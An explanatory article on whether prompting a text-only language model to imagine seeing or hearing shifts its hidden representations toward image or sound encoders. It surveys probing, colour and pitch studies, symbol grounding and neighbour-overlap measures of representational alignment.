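# Whether a language model's internal representations shift toward sight or sound when it is told to imagine seeing or hearing

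## What the question asks

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Some of these models are text-only, meaning that they learned from written descriptions of sights and sounds but never from images or recordings. The question is whether telling a text-only model to imagine seeing what a caption describes makes its internal states more like those of a model that learned from images. It also asks whether telling the model to imagine hearing what the caption describes makes those states more like those of a model that learned from sounds. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) tested several text-only models in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* and found that both shifts occur, at least in the states a model computes while it writes a reply.

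### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Before a language model processes text, a small program cuts it into tokens, which are common words, pieces of rarer words and punctuation marks. Qwen3, the family of models that Wang and colleagues mainly used, has a vocabulary of 151,669 tokens. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates every list, mixing in information from earlier tokens. After a few layers, the list for "bat" is therefore quite different depending on whether the sentence mentioned a dugout or a cave earlier.

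The list of numbers for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Qwen3.5-9B, a later, mid-sized model, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each, according to its model card, so a 20-token caption produces 640 hidden states, or about 2.6 million numbers. The numbers aren't labelled, so to find out what a hidden state holds, researchers either train a probe, a small model that predicts some property from it, such as the object's colour, or check which other texts produce similar states.

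A forward pass is one trip through all the model's layers. At the end, the model converts the last token's final hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. A reply of 128 tokens takes 128 passes, and the later passes depend on the model's own words as well as the user's.

Researchers can take the model's hidden states while it reads the prompt, before it has written anything, to get a single-pass representation, or average the hidden states as it writes to get a generative representation. In both cases, Wang and colleagues average over all layers and the relevant tokens, so each caption becomes one list of numbers.

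A model trained only to predict the next token just continues text. Given "Imagine seeing a baseball game", it could as easily write the second line of a short story as describe a game. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with good responses, which is called instruction tuning, and often add rewards for good answers. Qwen3 went through several such stages, some of which taught it to write out its reasoning before it answers, so its replies to the captions tend to open with a remark like "Okay, the user wants me to imagine" before giving the description. A sensory cue is an instruction to imagine seeing (SEE) or hearing (HEAR) what a caption describes. The no-cue baseline is the same prompt without the sensory wording.

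### How a picture or a sound becomes a list of numbers

A sensory encoder turns an image or sound into a list of numbers, roughly as the layers of a language model do with text. DINOv2, the image encoder in the main experiment, cuts a picture into small square patches, processes them much as a language model processes tokens, and produces 768 numbers for the whole picture. These numbers are arbitrary before training. Training makes them useful without labels or captions, through tasks built from the images alone. In one common task, the network receives two different crops of the same photograph and is adjusted until both produce nearly the same list, while the lists for the whole collection stay spread out. In another, the network learns to predict hidden patches from the visible ones. After training on enough images, the network produces similar lists for photographs with similar contents.

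Sound encoders learn in a similar way. They usually turn a recording into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch over time, and then process patches of the chart. BEATs, the sound encoder Wang and colleagues used, learned only from AudioSet, a large collection of everyday sounds.

These two encoders were chosen because they were trained without words. Wang and colleagues found that image encoders trained on pictures with captions agree more strongly with language models. Some of that agreement presumably arises because both kinds of model have learned from language. If a text-only model agrees with DINOv2, shared captions cannot be the reason.

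Researchers compare the two kinds of list by their geometry, meaning which items a model places near which others. They can't compare the lists number by number, because the lists differ in length and numbers in the same position are unrelated. Instead, they take about a thousand captions, each with its picture. For a given caption, they find which captions the language model places closest to it and which pictures the encoder places closest to the matching picture. The more these two sets of neighbours overlap, the better the geometries agree. Researchers usually call this agreement representational alignment, which is unrelated to aligning AI with human values.

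### Three claims that are easy to run together

"Language models can see without eyes" is the sort of summary that results like these attract. It blends three claims that need different evidence.

- **The structure claim:** a text-only model holds some perceptual structure, that is, something of the pattern of similarities among colours, pitches or tastes as people perceive them.
- **The shift claim:** a sensory cue moves the model's geometry toward that of the matching sensory encoder.
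- **The simulation claim:** this movement is perceptual simulation, the re-creation of a perceptual state, or of something that works like one, without the stimulus.

One of the Wikipedia captions in the experiment describes nasi goreng Pattaya, fried rice served in a pouch of omelette. Suppose a probe can read from the model's hidden states that the omelette is yellow and the parcel rounded. Then the structure claim holds for this dish. We would expect this from *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, where the similarity judgments of GPT models correlated with people's on all six sensory datasets. The shift claim could still fail, because colour and shape may be a tiny part of what the hidden states encode about the caption, and geography a much larger part. Without a cue, the caption's nearest neighbours included another Thai dish, but also a lizard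 from Sri Lanka and a Korean–Chinese cultural centre in Incheon. Telling the model to imagine seeing the dish might not change these neighbours, even if its hidden states encode the omelette's colour.

The caption did move under the SEE cue. The model wrote about rice, omelette, sauce and shrimp, and the caption's nearest neighbours became other foods, including filled pancakes and a plate of spaghetti. The image encoder also places the photograph near photographs of food, so the overlap between the two sets of neighbours increased. The shift is real for this caption, but it could have happened without any simulation. A librarian who files caption cards by subject could produce the same shift without ever having seen the dish. Asked for a visual description, she could copy the ingredients from a cookbook and then move the card from "Thailand" to "Food". Without picturing anything, she would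 have brought her filing closer to that of a colleague who sorts the photographs.

A model that simulated every scene it read about, with or without a cue to imagine it, would show no shift when the cue was added. So neither finding a shift nor failing to find one would settle whether a model simulates what it reads.

Wang and colleagues are mostly careful on this point. They write that a cued model behaves "as if" it had perceptual evidence. In an appendix, though, they state that the visual wording "biases the model toward perceptual simulation", which is a much stronger claim than a measurement of neighbours can support. What would count as simulation in a language model is a separate and partly philosophical problem.

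### The symbol grounding problem

Much of the interest in this question comes from an older puzzle. Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols inside a computer could have a meaning of their own, and not merely the meaning that people read into them. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown signs. This might just be possible for someone learning Chinese as a second language, since codebreakers have done something similar with ancient scripts by drawing on a first language and their experience of the world. Harnad thought it impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language. He proposed tying a basic set of symbols to the senses. The word "horse", for example, would depend on internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the retina, and on learned detectors for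 the features that distinguish horses from everything else. Other symbols could then get their meaning from this basic set.

A text-only model closely resembles the dictionary learner, but the fit is not exact. Harnad was writing about classical AI, in which explicit rules manipulate symbols according to their shape. He held that neural networks are not symbol systems in this sense, and he proposed them as the part of the machine that would learn categories from sensory input. Language models are neural networks, but text-only ones have no sensory input to learn from. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), whose title adapts Harnad's, also treats his problem as one for symbolic AI only. According to *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024), an analogous problem arises for models trained on text alone. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad holds that ChatGPT lacks any direct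 connection between its words and the things they refer to, and does not understand what it writes.

How much a shift in geometry matters depends on one's view of meaning. Wang and colleagues start from the idea that a symbol's meaning lies in its relations to other symbols. If so, a text-only model becomes somewhat better grounded when the relations among its representations come to match those in an image encoder, and neighbour overlap measures by how much. On Harnad's view, the model is no better grounded, because rearranging captions cannot connect the word "omelette" to an omelette.

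Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, take a position in between. They compare a word to an entry number in a codebook that a community shares. Text contains the numbers and the relations among them, so a model can learn from text which entries resemble each other. The contents of the entries come from the senses, and a model without senses can only infer them from neighbouring entries. They draw a parallel with people born blind, whose knowledge of how animals look agrees with sighted people's on most dimensions but diverges on colour. This seems a reasonable way to divide the question, and it suggests that we should expect a good result on geometry from a model that has the relations but lacks the contents. The field is still deeply divided on whether language models understand what they read and write, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*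 (2026).

### What "text-only" means in practice

Wang and colleagues describe the Qwen3 models as trained only on text, with no supervision from images or sound. This accurately describes the input, but the origin of the text is more complicated.

According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), the training data comprised about 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages and dialects. The developers used Qwen2.5-VL, a model that takes images as well as text, to extract text from a large volume of PDF-like documents, then refined the output with Qwen2.5, an earlier language model. This added trillions of tokens. They also used Qwen2.5 and its specialised versions for mathematics and code to write trillions more, including textbooks, questions with answers, instructions and code. Later in training, the smaller Qwen3 models also learned from the larger ones. Other developers use similar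 methods. For Trinity Large, another open model, the data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing material from the web (*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report*, 2026).

Some of Qwen3's training text passed through a model that had been trained on images. This is probably not a serious problem, because that model was copying the print on a page, which left little room for it to add information about how things look. A strict reader could still ask for the experiment to be run on a model trained without such text. People wrote the rest, and nearly all of them could see and hear and wrote down a great deal of what they saw and heard. Their writing is a far larger source of perceptual information, but it doesn't contaminate the experiment, because the structure claim is about whether perceptual structure survives in what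 people write.

The supply of suitable models is a stricter limit. An experimenter needs a model whose training data excluded images and sound, and whose hidden states are open to inspection, which in practice means one that anyone can download. Leading models of 2026 mostly fail the first requirement, and often both. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes the Gemini 3 series as "natively multimodal". Downloadable models can fail the first requirement too. The one in Google's *Gemma 4 12B* guide for developers runs on a personal computer and handles both video and speech. If a model like these shifted toward DINOv2 under the SEE cue, the result would be hard to interpret, because the cue might draw on what the model had learned from photographs.

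Qwen3 meets both conditions, and Wang and colleagues tested six sizes of it, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They repeated parts of the work on Meta's Llama 3 family and Microsoft's Phi-4. The newer Qwen3.5-9B, by contrast, has a built-in vision encoder and trained on a mix of text and other kinds of input from early on.

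## Perceptual structure in models trained only on text

A sensory cue may change how much of a text-only model's learning shows up in its hidden states, but it cannot add to what the model learned in training. So it helps to know first how much perceptual structure these models have without a cue. Researchers have found some for every sense discussed below, but a few of the most impressive results depend less on the language model than they seem to.

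### Probes and direct comparisons

To test whether a model's hidden states for colour words reflect how the colours look, we could train a probe to predict each colour's lightness from the hidden states, then test it on colours left out of training. If it predicts their lightness accurately, the hidden states contain information about lightness in some form.

We could also skip the training and compare similarities directly. For every pair of colour words, we compute the distance between their hidden states and look up how different the two colours appear to people. Then we correlate the two lists. This method comes from neuroscience, where it is called representational similarity analysis (RSA). Eighteen colours give 153 pairs, which yield one correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the two orderings match exactly.

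RSA normally uses every number in the hidden state. If twenty numbers out of a thousand track colour and the rest track grammar and word frequency, RSA may detect almost no agreement with colour perception. It can also detect agreement unrelated to perception, for example when the labels of similar stimuli happen to be spelled alike.

A probe can pick out the useful numbers in a hidden state and ignore the others, but it can also learn the task from its own training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this problem for grammar in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. A hidden state usually reveals which word it belongs to, so a flexible probe with enough examples can memorise that "cat" is a noun and "eat" a verb. It would then score well even if the hidden states didn't separate nouns from verbs.

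Their remedy is a control task, in which they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 part-of-speech tags, kept that tag wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. Random tags have no connection to language, so a probe can only get them right by memorising them. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, a language model of the time, a linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right, a selectivity of 26.0. A slightly more complex probe was almost indistinguishable on the real tags, at 97.3%, but got 92.8% of the random ones right, a selectivity of only 4.5.

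Not everyone accepts selectivity as a guide. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions why a probe should be penalised for memorising, and argues that complex probes make us less likely to misjudge what a model has learned. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the probes read a model with random weights, so the control score depends on the representation as well as on the probe. These are good reasons not to rank probes by selectivity alone, but some baseline is still needed, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still describes control tasks as one. For perceptual questions, a simpler safeguard is often to test the probe on words left out of its training data.

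### Colour words and the colour chart

Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, applied both methods to colour. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, which are small and old by current standards but were trained only on text. The human data came from a study in which 51 English speakers named each of 330 colour chips. Every chip has a position in CIELAB, a colour space with one axis for lightness, one from green to red and one from blue to yellow. The distance between two colours in this space roughly matches how different they look.

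For the direct comparison, they took the 18 most common colour terms and placed each at the average position of the chips that people had given that name. They obtained hidden states by putting the terms into simple sentences such as "I have a red skirt", with the same objects for every colour. The rank correlation between similarities in colour position and similarities in hidden states reached 0.24 in BERT's best layer and averaged 0.19 across layers. When they shuffled the colours' positions, no setup gave a significant correlation. The structure is therefore real but modest, and it depends little on BERT in particular. FastText, a much simpler method that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, reached 0.23, and plain statistics of which words occur near which reached 0.17. RoBERTa reached 0.33 when it read the bare colour words, but in that setup the scores varied widely between layers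 and averaged close to zero.

The probe results look far stronger. A linear map from word representations to CIELAB had a selectivity of up to 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA. Selectivity is the share of variance explained minus the share explained after shuffling. One problem is that the probe had to predict the positions of individual chips, which have no words of their own. Abdou and colleagues therefore represented each chip by a weighted average of the representations of the words people had used for it. If 40 people called a chip green and 11 called it blue, its representation was about four-fifths "green" and one-fifth "blue".

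That mixture contains a lot of information about where the chip lies on the chart, and would even if the lists for "green" and "blue" were random numbers. The control task doesn't detect this, because shuffling the chips' positions breaks the link between naming and position as well as any link between the language model and position. This is probably why the plain word statistics, with a selectivity of 0.70 to 0.72, came so close to BERT. A better control would give each colour word a random list and keep everything else the same. Until someone runs it, the correlation of 0.24 is the safer number to quote.

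### Colour, pitch, taste and emotion, layer by layer

The evidence from more recent models is clearer. In *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, Singh and Chopra (2026) tested Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.2-3B, Gemma-7B and Qwen3-4B without training any probes. They gave each model a short prompt for every stimulus and took the last token's hidden state at every layer. They measured the dissimilarity of two stimuli as one minus the cosine similarity of their hidden states.

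They then compared these dissimilarities with human ones using RSA and Procrustes analysis. For the Procrustes analysis, they drew a flat map of the stimuli from the model's dissimilarities and another from the human data, rotated one to fit the other as well as possible, and scored the fit. A correct overall layout scores well on this measure even when many individual pairs are slightly off.

| Domain | Example of a prompt | Layout at the best layer | Deeper layers |
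|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | "The description of the color given as #9B081A" | A circle close to the human colour wheel | Fades; in Qwen3-4B it briefly recovers first |
| Pitch | "The description of sound of musical tone 261.63 Hz" | A smooth arc | Gradually loses its shape |
| Taste | "The description of taste on tongue given by Quinine" | Basic tastes and mixtures in roughly the human order | Fades fast and unevenly |
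| Emotion | "Describe the person who is feeling Afraid" | Pleasant to unpleasant, calm to excited | Mostly persists |

In all four domains, the structure is weak in the first layers and clearest in the intermediate layers. Taste peaks earliest and has the least convincing match. Its maps fit well but its RSA scores are low, so the models capture the broad layout but get many pairwise similarities wrong.

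Singh and Chopra describe this rise and fall without explaining it, but part of the cause is probably simple. The last token of the colour prompt is only the end of a code such as #9B081A, and the first layers have not yet mixed in the rest of the code, so the hidden state there can't reflect the whole colour. The last layers prepare the prediction of the next token, and two similar reds may be followed by very different words. The pattern matters for experiments with cues because Wang and colleagues average over all layers, which combines layers where any perceptual structure is clearest with layers where it has mostly gone.

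The prompts themselves could explain some of this structure. A hex code gives a colour's red, green and blue values in two digits each, so a model that merely placed similar codes near each other would recover some of the geometry of colour. The pitch prompts give frequencies in hertz, and language models tend to arrange numbers along a curve whatever the numbers measure. We would therefore expect roughly a smooth arc of tones even if the model treated the frequencies as plain numbers. Octaves would be a harder test, because people hear middle C (261.63 Hz) and the C above it (about 523 Hz) as closely related even though the numbers are far apart.

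Singh and Chopra claim only that the models organise the stimuli in a similar way to humans. They warn against reading this match as evidence of human-like perception.

### Everyday sounds

In *What Do Language Models Hear?*, Ngo and Kim (2024) used sounds such as a barking dog or a harmonica, which appear in text much more often than tones in hertz. They ran phrases of the form "the sound of" plus an object through several text-only models, and ran recordings of the same objects through sound encoders. Their probe used two linear maps to project the representations of the phrases and recordings into a shared space. They trained the maps to move each recording closer to its own phrase and further from others.

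Ngo and Kim trained the probe on 70 classes of sound and tested it on 30 others, so it could not have memorised the test classes. For each test recording, the probe ranked 144 class names, and its answer counted as correct if the right name was in the top three. Random guessing would succeed 2.08% of the time. When they shuffled the lists of phrases among the classes as a control, accuracy fell to between 1% and 4%.

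The probe's accuracy depended heavily on the sound encoder. Across the language models, it ranged from 6% to 10% with AudioMAE, which learned from unlabelled recordings, and from 15% to 25% with PaSST. But PaSST had trained on labelled sounds, including labels from the dataset that Ngo and Kim used, so its lists already reflected the categories that people name. The AudioMAE result avoids this problem and is about three to five times chance. The language model mattered less. GloVe, another method with one fixed list per word, did about as well as BERT.

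Accuracy also varied widely between types of sound. In one test with GPT-2 XL and AudioMAE, the probe placed the right name in the top three for 93% of recordings of female speech, 78% for bass guitar and 23% for harmonica. Its training classes had included male speech, yelling and whispering, as well as acoustic and electric guitar. A probe trained on male speech could place female speech nearby because both are kinds of human voice, with little information about how either sounds. The same applies to bass guitar, whose nearest training classes were mostly other instruments in both the text and the sound space. The study therefore shows that text-only models arrange sounds somewhat as sound encoders do, but not how much of that arrangement reflects the sounds themselves and how much reflects their categories.

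### Judgments in words

A more direct approach is to ask the model. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh and colleagues gave GPT models pairs of stimuli in written form and asked how similar they were, ten times per pair. The best model's correlation with human ratings was 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.84 for colours, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for timbre. Ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants, so GPT-4 was close to the ceiling set by human agreement on both.

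The models rated two tones as less similar the further apart they were, but the ratings jumped at exactly 12 semitones, or one octave, as they do for Western listeners. To check that the models weren't looking up notes in a remembered table, Marjieh and colleagues shifted each frequency slightly so that it no longer matched any note, and the correlations stayed just as high. When they replaced the hex codes with ordinary colour names, GPT-4's correlation was still 0.79. When they replaced each colour with words that people associate with it, the correlation was 0.53. So good colour judgments don't require arithmetic on hex codes, which makes such arithmetic a somewhat less likely explanation for the colour circle in the hidden states.

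Unlike GPT-4, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 were not trained on images, but their correlations for colour were also above 0.6. GPT-4's advantage was no larger for colour than for pitch, which suggests that the advantage came from better training on text.

The judgments can't show how the hidden states are arranged. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 cited the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons where one frequency was double the other. Music theory books commonly mention that notes an octave apart sound alike, and a model can apply this rule when it writes its answer even if its hidden states for the two tones are far apart. Research on sensorimotor ratings suggests that hidden states can also contain structure that never appears in the answers.

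### Where agreement with people drops

Psychologists have asked people to rate how strongly they experience what a word refers to through each of the senses. In the largest English set of these ratings, the Lancaster norms, about 3,500 people rated nearly 40,000 words from 0 to 5 for six senses and for actions with five parts of the body. For example, a person might rate how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their hands. The six senses are the usual five plus interoception, which covers sensations inside the body such as hunger or a racing heart.

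In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google's PaLM and Gemini. The ratings covered the senses, movement and seven features not tied to either, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is. The researchers tested whether each model agreed with an individual person as well as one person agrees with another. They found no sign of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons for the seven general features, 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. The six sensory and movement comparisons without a shortfall all came from GPT-4, which had trained on images, and none came from the text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM.

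Xu and colleagues offer some evidence that training on images helps. GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was greatest on features that correlate with vision in people's ratings, and this link explained about 70% of the variation in the improvement. For Gemini and PaLM it explained 26%. But the models in each pair differ in much more than images. Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, compared GPT-4 with GPT-4o, which also takes sound and video, and found GPT-4o no better grounded by this measure.

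The ratings also measure how much each sense matters to a concept, rather than similarity within a sense. Rating "flower" 5 for sight and 4 for smell, for example, doesn't describe how a flower looks. A model could therefore match the ratings poorly and still place orange between red and yellow.

The information can be present in text even when a rating is poor. Chen, Parti and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts*, collected similar ratings from Mandarin speakers and used a linear probe to predict them from fixed word vectors trained on Chinese web pages and news. On words the probe had not trained on, predicted and actual ratings correlated at 0.62 on average, and at 0.78 for sight. For "breakfast", people gave taste 4.5 and smell 3.9, and the probe predicted 3.0 and 2.3. The overall geometry of the words, computed from all 11 predicted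 ratings, correlated at 0.54 with the geometry computed from people's ratings.

GPT-4o-mini, a far more capable model, matched people poorly when it had to write the ratings itself. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (Wu, Conde and colleagues, 2026) found that its English sight ratings had a correlation of −0.08 with those of people. The geometry computed from all its ratings correlated at only 0.19 with the human one. Fine-tuning, a short round of further training on human ratings, raised the second correlation to 0.72.

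The model Wu and colleagues trained may have already had much of the information it needed and learned how people use a rating scale. They conclude instead that training reorganised the model's semantic space, but they measured the ratings it wrote, not its hidden states. The simpler reading fits their other results at least as well. Training on Dutch ratings raised agreement on English words to 0.58, and training on the senses alone also improved ratings of movement, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on the same subject in a question-and-answer format helped much less. GPT-4o-mini was also trained on images, so the study doesn't show what a model can learn from text alone. It does show that a model's default answers can leave out much of what it has learned, and a sensory cue might narrow that kind of gap.

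Findings on taste and smell are hard to reconcile. Chen and colleagues found the lowest correlation, 0.39, for taste. Gupta, Mintz and Thomason (2026), in *Words that make SENSE*, predicted the Lancaster norms from three kinds of English word representation. Their errors were smallest for taste and smell and largest for sight and hearing, and they concluded that text captures taste and smell well.

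Most of the conflict probably comes from how the ratings are distributed. Hardly any words refer to things with a taste. In the Chinese data, over 80% of words scored below 1 for taste and for smell, so a probe that predicted 0.5 for every word would make small errors on most of them without capturing anything about either sense. Rank correlation can instead understate what a probe captures, because it depends largely on the order of the words rated near zero. That order is mostly noise, such as whether "justice" is rated higher or lower for taste than "window". To find out how well text captures taste, we'd need to look only at words for things that people eat and drink.

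### How word counts can produce a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how the geometry of a model's representations of months, years and places arises from text. The geometry follows if how often two words occur near each other depends only on the distance between the things they name, such as the number of months between March and June. The same explanation may extend to colour, which would account for why text contains a colour wheel.

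In an example with invented counts, the words red, orange, yellow, green, blue and purple are arranged in that order around a wheel. Each pair would appear together in 100 passages if the words were scattered at random, but neighbours on the wheel actually appear together more often and opposites less often. A pair's score is its actual count minus 100, divided by 100.

| Steps apart on the wheel | Shared passages | Score |
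|---|---|---|
| 0 (the same word twice) | 180 | 0.8 |
| 1 (red and orange) | 130 | 0.3 |
| 2 (red and yellow) | 70 | −0.3 |
| 3 (red and green) | 20 | −0.8 |

A method such as word2vec gives each word a list of numbers. In effect, it adjusts the lists until the dot product of any two (the sum of the products of their matching entries) is close to the score for those two words. If each list has only two numbers, each word is a point on a plane, and the best solution spaces the six words evenly around a circle. The dot product of two points on the circle is the radius squared times the cosine of the angle between them. With a radius of 0.856, the four possible dot products are 0.73, 0.37, −0.37 and −0.73, close to the scores in the table.

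The remaining errors are 0.07, −0.07, 0.07 and −0.07. Adding a third number that alternates between 0.26 and −0.26 around the wheel removes them exactly. The result is a circle with a slight ripple, computed only from a table of counts. Karkada and colleagues use a slightly different score, which divides by the average of the actual and expected frequencies, but it also gives a circle.

Their general result has the same form. If the words are evenly spaced on a loop and co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, then the representations consist of waves around the loop. With many words, the size of the wave that completes *n* cycles approaches, up to a common factor,

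*aₙ* = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²*n*²)),

where σ sets how slowly co-occurrence falls off. The sizes shrink as *n* grows. For σ = 0.5, the first wave is about 1.8 times as large as the second. The wave with one cycle gives the circle, and the faster ones give the ripples. Years don't loop back on themselves, so they form a bent line instead. Karkada and colleagues found the predicted shapes in word representations trained on Wikipedia and in the hidden states of large language models.

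In another experiment, they deleted every count of two months occurring together and retrained the word representations. The months still formed a circle in the right order. Many other words, such as "ski" and "beach", are associated with a season, and the months get their positions from how often they occur with these words. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to produce the circle, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, did not produce it.

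Karkada and colleagues did not run these tests on colours, but they suggest that the same explanation applies. Real colour words also follow a less regular pattern than my invented counts. Red and green often appear together, in descriptions of traffic lights and Christmas decorations, although they are nearly opposite on the colour wheel. Abdou and colleagues found that colour terms which tend to occur in set combinations matched CIELAB less well. So if the theory holds for colour, the indirect route is likely to matter more. Red and orange would end up near each other because both appear with fire, rust and autumn leaves.

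A circle of hues in a language model shows that the text it learned from had a circular pattern in it. Karkada and colleagues call this colour wheel a form of perceptual grounding, but their own mathematics gives a reason for caution about that phrase, because the months form a circle by the same process and are not seen or heard. Human vision presumably put the colour pattern into the text, but the model needs nothing like vision to pick it up.

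*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Representations Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* presents a related theory about categories. Words close together in a taxonomy, such as two kinds of dog, occur together more often, and the paper shows that word representations will therefore separate the broad branches first and the finer ones later. This would explain why the sound probe found female speech so easily, without any contribution from how voices sound.

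### What people don't bother to write

Text is a skewed record of how things look, because people mostly write what their readers don't already know. They rarely mention that a banana is yellow, but they do mention when it is green or brown. Researchers call this reporting bias. It means that a model can't learn an object's usual colour simply by counting how often each colour word appears with the noun. Stock phrases such as "black sheep" and "white wine" also distort these counts, since most sheep are white and white wine is closer to yellow.

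The bias affects what a model learns about single objects more than what it learns about the relations among colours. A model can learn that orange lies between red and yellow without any text saying so, as long as the three words appear in sufficiently similar contexts. This may partly explain why models trained only on text reproduce the colour wheel so well. It also suggests that a model could represent the colour wheel accurately and still be wrong about the colour of a particular object.

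People leave the colour of a banana out of their writing because it is obvious, but they leave out tastes and smells partly because they lack the words to describe them. Chen and colleagues cite this lack of words to explain why text predicts taste and smell ratings less well than sight ratings. A reader who has never smelled a banana learns almost nothing from the description "it smells like a banana".

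### What people born blind know about colour

People blind from birth are in some ways the closest human comparison to a text-only model, at least for colour. Colour can't be touched, smelled or heard, so they learn about it mainly through language. According to the *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, many blind people know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and they can reason about why an object has the colour it does. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* reports more generally that people blind from birth acquire concepts that strongly resemble those of sighted people, including concepts of things usually learned by sight.

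This independently supports the structure claim. If people who have never seen colour can learn the layout of the colour wheel from what others say, a model can plausibly learn it from text.

The comparison between blind people and language models is limited because blind people can ask questions, and they can touch a ripe tomato and an unripe one while someone tells them which is red. They also learn from much less language than the models do. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would take 20,000 years to read the text used to train GPT-3.

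Even so, text-only models and blind people may have similar gaps in what they know about colour. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* reports that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural things, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about those of other manufactured objects. People talk about why stop signs are red but have little reason to discuss the colour of a particular stapler, so we should expect text-only models to do worst on objects like staplers too.

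## How the similarity of two representations is measured

Researchers can check a model's arrangement of colours against a colour chart and its arrangement of tones against their frequencies. Whole scenes, such as a baseball game or a plate of fried rice, have no such standard, so researchers have to compare two models with each other. They test whether a text-only model arranges captions as an image encoder arranges the matching pictures. The usual measure is easy to compute by hand for a few captions, but interpreting a score is much harder, and researchers argued for most of 2026 about how to do it.

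### Neighbour overlap

Suppose we have *n* captions, each with its picture, and the language model turns caption *i* into a list of numbers *zᵢ*. The similarity of two captions is the cosine of the angle between their lists:

*K*(*i*, *j*) = (*zᵢ* · *zⱼ*) / (|*zᵢ*| |*zⱼ*|)

The cosine similarity of two lists of numbers is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarities of all pairs among *n* inputs form an *n*-by-*n* table, the similarity matrix, which papers also call the kernel. The image encoder gives a second matrix for the pictures. The two matrices have the same size even when the two models' lists differ in length, so we can compare them entry by entry.

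Let *Nᵢ* be the *k* captions most similar to caption *i* according to the language model, and *Mᵢ* the *k* pictures most similar to picture *i* according to the encoder. Neighbour overlap is the share of neighbours that the two sets have in common, averaged over all items:

overlap = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*Nᵢ* ∩ *Mᵢ*| / *k*

Here is an invented example with six captions: tomato soup in a red bowl, a Thai green curry, a Thai temple, a village church, a fire engine and a lighthouse. The numbers above the diagonal are similarities between the language model's representations, and those below it are similarities between the image encoder's.

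| | Soup | Curry | Temple | Church | Fire engine | Lighthouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | – | 0.62 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| Curry | 0.70 | – | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Temple | 0.10 | 0.14 | – | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Church | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.50 | – | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Fire engine | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.18 | – | 0.25 |
| Lighthouse | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.30 | – |

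With *k* = 2, we look up the two highest similarities for each item in each model.

| Item | Neighbours in the language model | Neighbours in the image encoder | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | curry, church | curry, fire engine | 1 |
| Curry | soup, temple | soup, temple | 2 |
| Temple | church, curry | church, lighthouse | 1 |
| Church | temple, lighthouse | lighthouse, temple | 2 |
| Fire engine | church, lighthouse | lighthouse, soup | 1 |
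| Lighthouse | church, temple | church, temple | 2 |

The models share 9 of 12 neighbours, so the overlap is 0.75. The temple's neighbours differ between the models because the language model places it near the curry, which is also Thai. The soup's neighbours differ partly because the encoder places it near another red object.

Much of the 0.75 overlap is due to chance because there are so few items. Even if the two models had nothing in common, each of a caption's *k* neighbours would have a *k*/(*n* − 1) chance of being among the picture's neighbours. This chance level is 0.4 here. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, the usual setting for pictures, it is about 0.0098, or roughly one shared neighbour for every ten captions.

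Wang and colleagues use this measure with 1,024 captions for each set of pictures and 975 for each set of sounds. To estimate the uncertainty, they resample the captions 1,000 times, with repeats, and recompute the overlap each time. Their error bars therefore show how much the overlap varies with the choice of captions, but not with the prompt's wording.

### Measures that use every pair

Neighbour overlap uses little of the information in the matrix. In the example, the language model's similarity between the temple and the curry could fall from 0.48 to 0.31 without changing the score, because the curry would still be the temple's second-nearest neighbour.

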